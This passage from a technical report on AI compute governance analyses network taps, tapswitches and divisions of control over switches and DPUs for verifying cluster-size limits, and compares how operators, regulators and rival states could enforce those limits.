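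**The external boundary** is cheap because little data crosses it. According to nacicankaya, a unit of 256 H100 accelerators could produce about 385,000 tokens per second when answering users. Some services send every token in its own message of about 250 bytes, so the unit's output would be

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second,

or less than 1 Gbit/s. A data centre with 200,000 accelerators would produce about 600 Gbit/s. In case other traffic is much heavier, nacicankaya allows for 100 times as much. Handling that would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each, a total of $885,000. He compares this with an estimated $9.3 billion for Colossus 1, a data centre of that size built by xAI. The equipment comes to slightly less than 0.01% of the cost.

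The estimate has a large safety margin, but Cankaya lists the mix of traffic at the boundary as an open question. His figures also assume that operators mainly answer user requests. A data centre that regularly imports large training datasets would need more capacity.

Boundary taps would not enforce a limit on cluster size or back-end bandwidth. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, explain that their version aims to prevent the Prover from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but would not directly stop that work inside the data centre. The device hashes the contents of every packet, and the Verifier can later ask the Prover to produce the original data in a secure facility. The device also changes packet timing and rewrites the parts of packet headers that could contain hidden messages. This design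 depends on physical monitoring to ensure all external traffic passes through the device.

**Back-end taps** can capture gradients directly, but they produce far too much data to keep. In nacicankaya's cheapest design, the Verifier puts a splitter on each of the roughly 256 links between one unit and the others. An optical switch sends the light from one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder, and the Prover cannot tell which link the Verifier is recording. The equipment costs about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price.

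Even a tiny sample of traffic can catch repeated violations. Suppose the taps capture 0.01% of traffic and two units make one undeclared exchange in every training step. If each exchange has an independent 0.01% chance of capture, the Verifier has a 95% chance of capturing at least one after 30,000 steps, or about 17 hours at two seconds per step. To help the Verifier recognise undeclared data in the sample, nacicankaya suggests requiring the Prover to label each transfer with its job, training step and position in the model.

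The cheapest taps would miss a training job inside a single unit, because that job's gradients need not cross the links between units. To capture them, the Verifier would have to tap the 256 links between the unit's adapters and its leaf switches. These are often short links that use multimode fibre, a cheaper type that leaves little spare signal for a tap. nacicankaya finds that a passive splitter would work on them only if it took 5% of the light and the cable had no extra connectors. Otherwise the operator would have to replace transceivers and fibre, which could add about 1% to the data centre's cost. Choosing suitable parts from the start would add only about 0.1%.

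Splitters can also make the network less reliable. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light weakens the signal by about 0.5 decibels, and the joints between fibres weaken it slightly more. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that some links have much less spare signal than others. nacicankaya expects that this small loss would measurably increase failures across many links. A single failed link can interrupt a training job. Engineers at Amodo Design are studying how well passive splitters work at these speeds.

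Encryption can make a recording useless. The Prover could keep the keys and hand them over later, but some hardware creates keys that even the operator cannot read. Counting bytes or comparing which links were active would still work on encrypted traffic.

Some systems are even harder to tap. Google's TPU pods send light in both directions through the same fibre, and their optical circuit switches use up much of the spare signal. NVLink runs over copper inside NVIDIA's racks, and passive splitters don't work on copper. nacicankaya therefore expects Verifiers to rely more on boundary and storage taps as these systems grow.

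A limited supply of optical switches would delay a worldwide scheme. For a stock equivalent to 100 million H100 accelerators, nacicankaya's design would need about 390,000 of them to select which links to record. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023 and, by one forecast, will make more than 50,000 in 2029. He recommends starting at the external boundary, adding storage taps within about a year and extending to the back-end network over several years.

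### Switches that copy sampled traffic

For copper links such as NVLink, nacicankaya considers a modified switch chip, which he calls a "tapswitch", that would copy a sample of its traffic to a separate monitoring connection. The data is already digital inside the chip, so the manufacturer would need to add only a small circuit, about as complex as those it includes for testing. The copying would not delay the original traffic. Placing signal repeaters in the link instead would add about 60 nanoseconds or more each time data passed through one.

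Existing racks would need new switches before a Verifier could use this method. The proposal is an engineering judgement, and nacicankaya does not report a prototype.

Many ordinary switches can copy traffic from one port to another for monitoring. Telecommunications companies use this feature and separate taps for lawful interception. A cluster's operator could turn the copying off or choose which ports to copy, so the feature would be useful mainly when the operator is not the party under inspection. A tapswitch could remove those settings from the operator's control.

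A tapswitch is still less independent than a splitter. If the Prover replaced or altered it, the Verifier could lose both enforcement of the rule and the traffic record. A complete loss of data would be obvious, but a modified chip might leave selected packets out of the sample. To check for this, the Verifier could compare the copied traffic with counts from the adapters on back-end links. NVLink has no back-end adapter, so the Verifier would need trusted counters in the accelerators or some other source.

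The basic recording technology works in commercial use. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange, which used 60 Arista devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its network in Frankfurt. The exchange was recording its own network, whereas an AI Verifier would have to put equipment in a data centre that the Prover runs. Cankaya says researchers have not yet worked out how to install the taps securely and supply them with power.

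Two projects may provide better evidence. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the company is building with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 accelerators. The system will repeat parts of the recorded work to check the Prover's account. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test site where researchers would attack combinations of network measurements, attestation, power readings and repeated computation to see which still work and at what cost.

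## Deciding who controls the switches and the adapters

Inspectors can confirm that a cluster contains the approved devices, but whoever administers those devices can still change the rule they apply. In a cloud, the administrator is the operator, who wants to enforce the rule on tenants. If the operator is the Prover, the party that must obey the rule, then it also controls the devices that enforce the rule.

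### From checking tenants to checking the operator

Suppose an operator has built all of Oracle's protections and must now obey the 256-port cap itself. It could connect a 257th adapter like this:

1. Its staff enter the adapter's GUID in the inventory.
2. The allocation software generates a new topology file and partition list.
3. The subnet manager loads them and activates the port, using valid management keys.
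4. The switches raise no alert, because the new link matches the file.

The protections in this example all worked. Oracle explains that only its own internal system can update the partition settings. This prevents tenants from changing them but doesn't restrict Oracle. Ethernet has the same weakness, because the operator can issue a 257th certificate for 802.1X.

Because stronger locks would not stop authorised changes, a regulator needs either a way to learn about those changes, with penalties for hiding them, or a share of the keys.

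### Owner control of a DPU

Moving the rule to a DPU changes which machine enforces it, but usually not who sets it. Neither zero-trust mode nor ASTRA gives an outside party any control. Zero-trust mode does not restrict the operator, and NVIDIA provides no way to stop an administrator on the Arm cores from turning it off. According to NVIDIA, ASTRA puts the cloud provider in charge of the back-end adapters.

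The owner can also choose which operating system the DPU accepts. NVIDIA's *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)* explains that the standard settings accept NVIDIA's signed software and any suitable system whose loader Microsoft has signed, so secure boot doesn't tie the DPU to one approved set of traffic rules. The owner can add its own signing keys or turn secure boot off from a menu. A password protects the menu, but NVIDIA publishes the default password, "bluefield".

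A Verifier could use these keys to gain some control, although NVIDIA's guide does not discuss that use. While the check is on, an update file that replaces the keys must be signed with the old ones. If the Verifier held the only signing key the DPU accepted, the Prover could not install a different operating system without the Verifier's signature.

The Verifier would also need the menu and BMC passwords, because the Prover could otherwise turn the check off. Even then, the check covers the operating system but not the traffic rules, which an administrator can change while the DPU is running. Adding keys by hand requires access to each card's console. NVIDIA warns that this does not scale, and the 128-rack Vera Rubin cluster has 2,304 DPUs.

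The manufacturer, NVIDIA, also holds a key, which it uses to sign the firmware that runs before the operating system. The Prover and the Verifier therefore both depend on NVIDIA, whichever of them controls the rest of the card.

### Four ways to divide control

The comparison below is an inference from product manuals and from proposals about AI chips, because none of those sources compares these arrangements for network equipment.

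The simplest arrangement is for the operator to run everything and send the Verifier its topology file, DPU rules and record of changes. This needs no new equipment, but the Verifier cannot tell a false report from a true one until somebody inspects the cluster.

With read-only access, the Verifier can query the subnet manager or the DPUs directly. It could notice a 257th port within minutes but not block it. The operator still runs the software that answers the queries, so the Verifier would have to check some answers against the physical cluster.

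Baker and colleagues describe a stronger version for AI chips that need a regular licence to keep working. Only a few of the Prover's own chips could approve licences, and the Verifier would monitor all communication with them. The Prover would make every decision, but the Verifier would know about each one. On a network, the subnet manager could refuse any new topology file that lacked approval from one of a few monitored signing devices. Sabotaging those devices could stop the Prover from approving anything, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backups in highly secure locations.

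Joint approval requires both parties to sign each change. The closest proposal is the adjustable cap from O'Gara and colleagues, which only a trusted body can raise. InfiniBand's management keys do not support joint approval, because a device accepts commands from anyone who has the right key. The subnet manager would have to check both signatures before sending a command and run on a machine that neither party could alter alone. Ansari rates a similar idea, joint cryptographic approval of training runs, as speculative and notes that nobody has built a prototype.

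If the Verifier has control, it runs the subnet manager or administers the DPUs. The Prover has more reason to refuse Verifier control of the DPUs. A subnet manager controls which machines can communicate but does not handle their data. The BlueField-4 DPU can start servers and load their operating systems over the network, according to NVIDIA, and ASTRA coordinates encryption keys across a server's networks. A Verifier with administrative access to these functions might be able to alter the Prover's software or read its traffic.

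| Arrangement | Repairs | Expansion | Outage | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator control with reports | Operator replaces parts and reports later | Operator adds ports and reports later | Operator restores service; records may have a gap | Cluster keeps running; Verifier can demand an inspection |
| Read-only access | Operator replaces parts; Verifier checks the change | Verifier can detect new ports but not block them | Verifier may lose its view as well | Operator can cut off access, but the Verifier will notice |
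| Joint approval | Both sign, or agree on spares in advance | New ports wait for both signatures | Existing connections can continue; changes may wait | Either party can block changes |
| Verifier control | Operator waits for the Verifier | Verifier decides | Operator depends on the Verifier's staff | Verifier can stop the cluster |

Repairs are the hardest case for joint approval, because they are frequent and urgent. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement of broken hardware as an open research question. An illustrative calculation for the 2,048-accelerator cluster shows what a delay could cost. Suppose 2% of parts fail each year, a dispute blocks all replacements for two weeks, and the operator stops using any server with a disconnected adapter. The expected number of failed adapters is

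2,048 × 2% × 14/365 ≈ 1.6,

and each one takes a server with eight accelerators out of use. For the 64 leaf switches, the same calculation gives 0.05 failures, or about a 5% chance of losing one. In a rail network, that would affect 32 servers with 256 accelerators. The average loss is about 13 accelerators in both cases, but a switch failure is much rarer and far more disruptive.

An InfiniBand topology file lists both switches and adapters, so requiring both parties to approve the file could delay repairs to either kind of device. The parties could avoid most of these delays by approving a stock of inspected spares in advance. The operator could then swap in an approved spare immediately, but would still need both signatures to add a port. An expansion usually takes months to plan, so waiting for a signature would add little delay.

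An outage can unexpectedly change who controls the network. NVIDIA's *Configuring UFM-SDN Appliance with External UFM SMs* describes extra subnet managers that take over if the main one fails or stops for maintenance. The main appliance copies its subnet manager configuration to all of them, so a Verifier that hosted one would have convenient read-only access to each new configuration. But the Verifier would also be running the Prover's network if the main appliance failed.

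Ansari also identifies the unsolved problem of what should happen when one signatory does not respond. If silence blocks a change, either party can obstruct repairs by doing nothing. If silence counts as approval after a set time, a Prover can try to keep the Verifier from answering. One possible compromise is to let a repair go ahead after two days of silence but never to approve an expansion by default.

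### How much one fault or command could stop

The effect of a hardware fault depends on where the device sits, while that of a hostile command depends more on how many devices one management system controls. The table applies this to the 2,048-accelerator cluster, assuming rail wiring and one front-end DPU per server.

| Component | One fault | One hostile command |
|---|---|---|
| Spine switch | Removes one of 32 routes between leaf switches | Same |
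| Leaf switch | Disconnects one adapter in each of 32 servers | Same |
| DPU | Cuts one server off from the front-end network | Same |
| Subnet manager | Existing connections can continue, but new ports wait | Could disconnect all 2,048 accelerators |
| DPU management software | DPUs should keep their current rules | Could cut off all 256 servers |

Even a small fault can interrupt a large job, because an all-reduce needs data from every member. If one server fails, a job on all 2,048 accelerators may have to stop, but the operator can restart it from a saved copy without that server. If a command disconnects the whole cluster, the operator has nothing to restart the job on.

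A standby server helps if the main server breaks, but it doesn't protect against a bad instruction. NVIDIA's *UFM High-Level Architecture* explains that UFM can run only one subnet manager and one SHARP aggregation manager at a time. If an administrator or intruder makes a harmful change to the configuration, the process that keeps the standby up to date copies that change too.

DPUs carry this risk too, even though there are more of them. NVIDIA's management framework discovers, configures and updates DPUs across a whole data centre, so one faulty update could reach every server. The operator could limit the damage by updating a few at a time.

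Control of DPUs is easier to divide than control of an InfiniBand network. If each group of 32 servers had its own DPU management system and passwords, an intruder with one group's passwords could reach 256 accelerators instead of 2,048. Dividing control of the InfiniBand network would require splitting the network into subnets, each with its own manager.

Under the first two arrangements, only the operator can legitimately issue a command that stops the cluster, while under Verifier control the Verifier can. Joint approval prevents either from stopping the cluster alone, but only if it is required for tightening the rule as well as relaxing it. In the design from O'Gara and colleagues, chips automatically restrict or stop communication when the authorised body lowers their cap, so someone who stole that body's key could disconnect every cluster that accepts it.

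Baker and colleagues suggest physical limits on how separate monitoring devices can communicate. If the devices had no internet connection, the Verifier could not easily send a message to many of them at once, which would make sabotage harder. The parties could apply the same idea to switches and DPUs by allowing changes only from a terminal inside the data centre, with the Prover's staff present. This would slow urgent changes but stop a remote intruder from using the Verifier's key.

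Governments may reject Verifier control even if it is technically secure. Ansari expects many states to oppose any system that lets another country disable their computing, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot remotely shut down a nuclear facility.

### Separate devices owned by the Verifier

A Verifier could leave the switches and adapters under the Prover's control and add its own equipment. Baker and colleagues argue that a chip that both runs AI workloads and verifies them has to balance performance against security. A separate device can be simpler, and the Verifier can buy it from suppliers it trusts. They think extensive hardware checks are most necessary when a device comes from an untrusted supplier and the Prover operates it. In a dispute between rival states, both conditions could apply to ordinary switches and adapters.

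Separate devices also reduce the need for chips that both sides trust. In the low-trust design described earlier, each side relies on its own chips, and they share only passive glass splitters. One splitter copies traffic to the Verifier's device, which hashes it, and a second copies the device's output to the Prover. The Prover calculates the same hashes on its own equipment and can confirm that the Verifier's device sent nothing else.

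This works well if the rule only requires a record. The Prover could rewrite the subnet manager's entire configuration, but any new traffic on a tapped link would still appear in the Verifier's record.

Separate devices work less well if the rule must block traffic, because a passive splitter cannot stop a packet. A bandwidth limiter in the cable's path could do so, but the Verifier would then own a device that could cut the Prover off. Separate devices remove the need for shared chips but don't settle who may stop the cluster.

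The Prover must also make sure that the Verifier's equipment contains no hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose simple, published designs that are the same for all parties. The Prover would scan the devices and take a random sample apart. But specialised security hardware is not necessarily reliable. They cite a 2020 case in which a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module.

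The case for separate devices is therefore strongest between rival states, which would otherwise have to trust equipment from the other side. A domestic regulator and a company may both accept the manufacturer's signed firmware, which could save them the cost of duplicate equipment.

### Choosing a placement for each case

The laws and policies that Ansari reviews apply to companies rather than to switches or adapters. The EU AI Act imposes extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's order, since revoked, imposed reporting duties, and the UK relies on voluntary evaluations. Ansari finds that none of the three has an independent technical way to check the computing figures companies report.

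A port limit would enforce the EU threshold only indirectly, by delaying runs that reach it rather than preventing them. At the sustained speed used in the earlier examples, 256 accelerators would need about three years to perform 10^25 operations.

Recent proposals consider network equipment but leave its legal role open. O'Gara and colleagues do not settle which component should enforce the rules, and they ask how enforcing them in network equipment could avoid disrupting work unrelated to AI training.

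A cloud operator policing its tenants has a fairly easy choice because it controls both the switches and the adapters and can use each as a backup for the other.

A domestic regulator should probably start with the switches and their management system, because relatively few devices determine which ports can communicate. Ansari expects commercial companies to evade rules mainly through firmware and software, not physical attacks on chips. Read-only access, surprise inspections and penalties for false reports could deter much of this evasion. DPU attestation could provide a second source of evidence. Joint approval is worth its extra complexity mainly for expansions.

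Rival states have much less reason to trust the manufacturer. NVIDIA is a US company, so if China were checking a US cluster, the firmware signatures would come from a company subject to the Prover's laws. Repairs would also need close supervision. Scher and Thiergart propose joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and think this could be feasible within two years. Their proposal is mainly about AI chips, but the same monitoring could record every replacement switch and adapter.

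The states would also have to decide who acts as the Verifier. Baker and colleagues think a Prover may find it easier to trust an independent body, but such a body could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. As a possible compromise, they suggest a national office that employs citizens of other countries.

The recommendations in the table are inferences from this evidence. No published trial has compared these placements.

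| Case | Main place to enforce the rule | Supporting evidence or controls | Who controls changes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator policing tenants | Leaf switches and locked adapters or DPUs | Inventory and alerts | Operator | In commercial use |
| Domestic regulator checking an operator | Leaf switches and their management system | DPU attestation and surprise inspections | Operator, with read-only access for the regulator and joint approval of expansions | Most components exist; joint approval needs development |
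| Rival states checking each other | Separate taps or limiters at the boundaries of pods | Switch and adapter records, guards and inspections | Each side controls its own devices; both approve changes to shared parts | Design studies and early prototypes |
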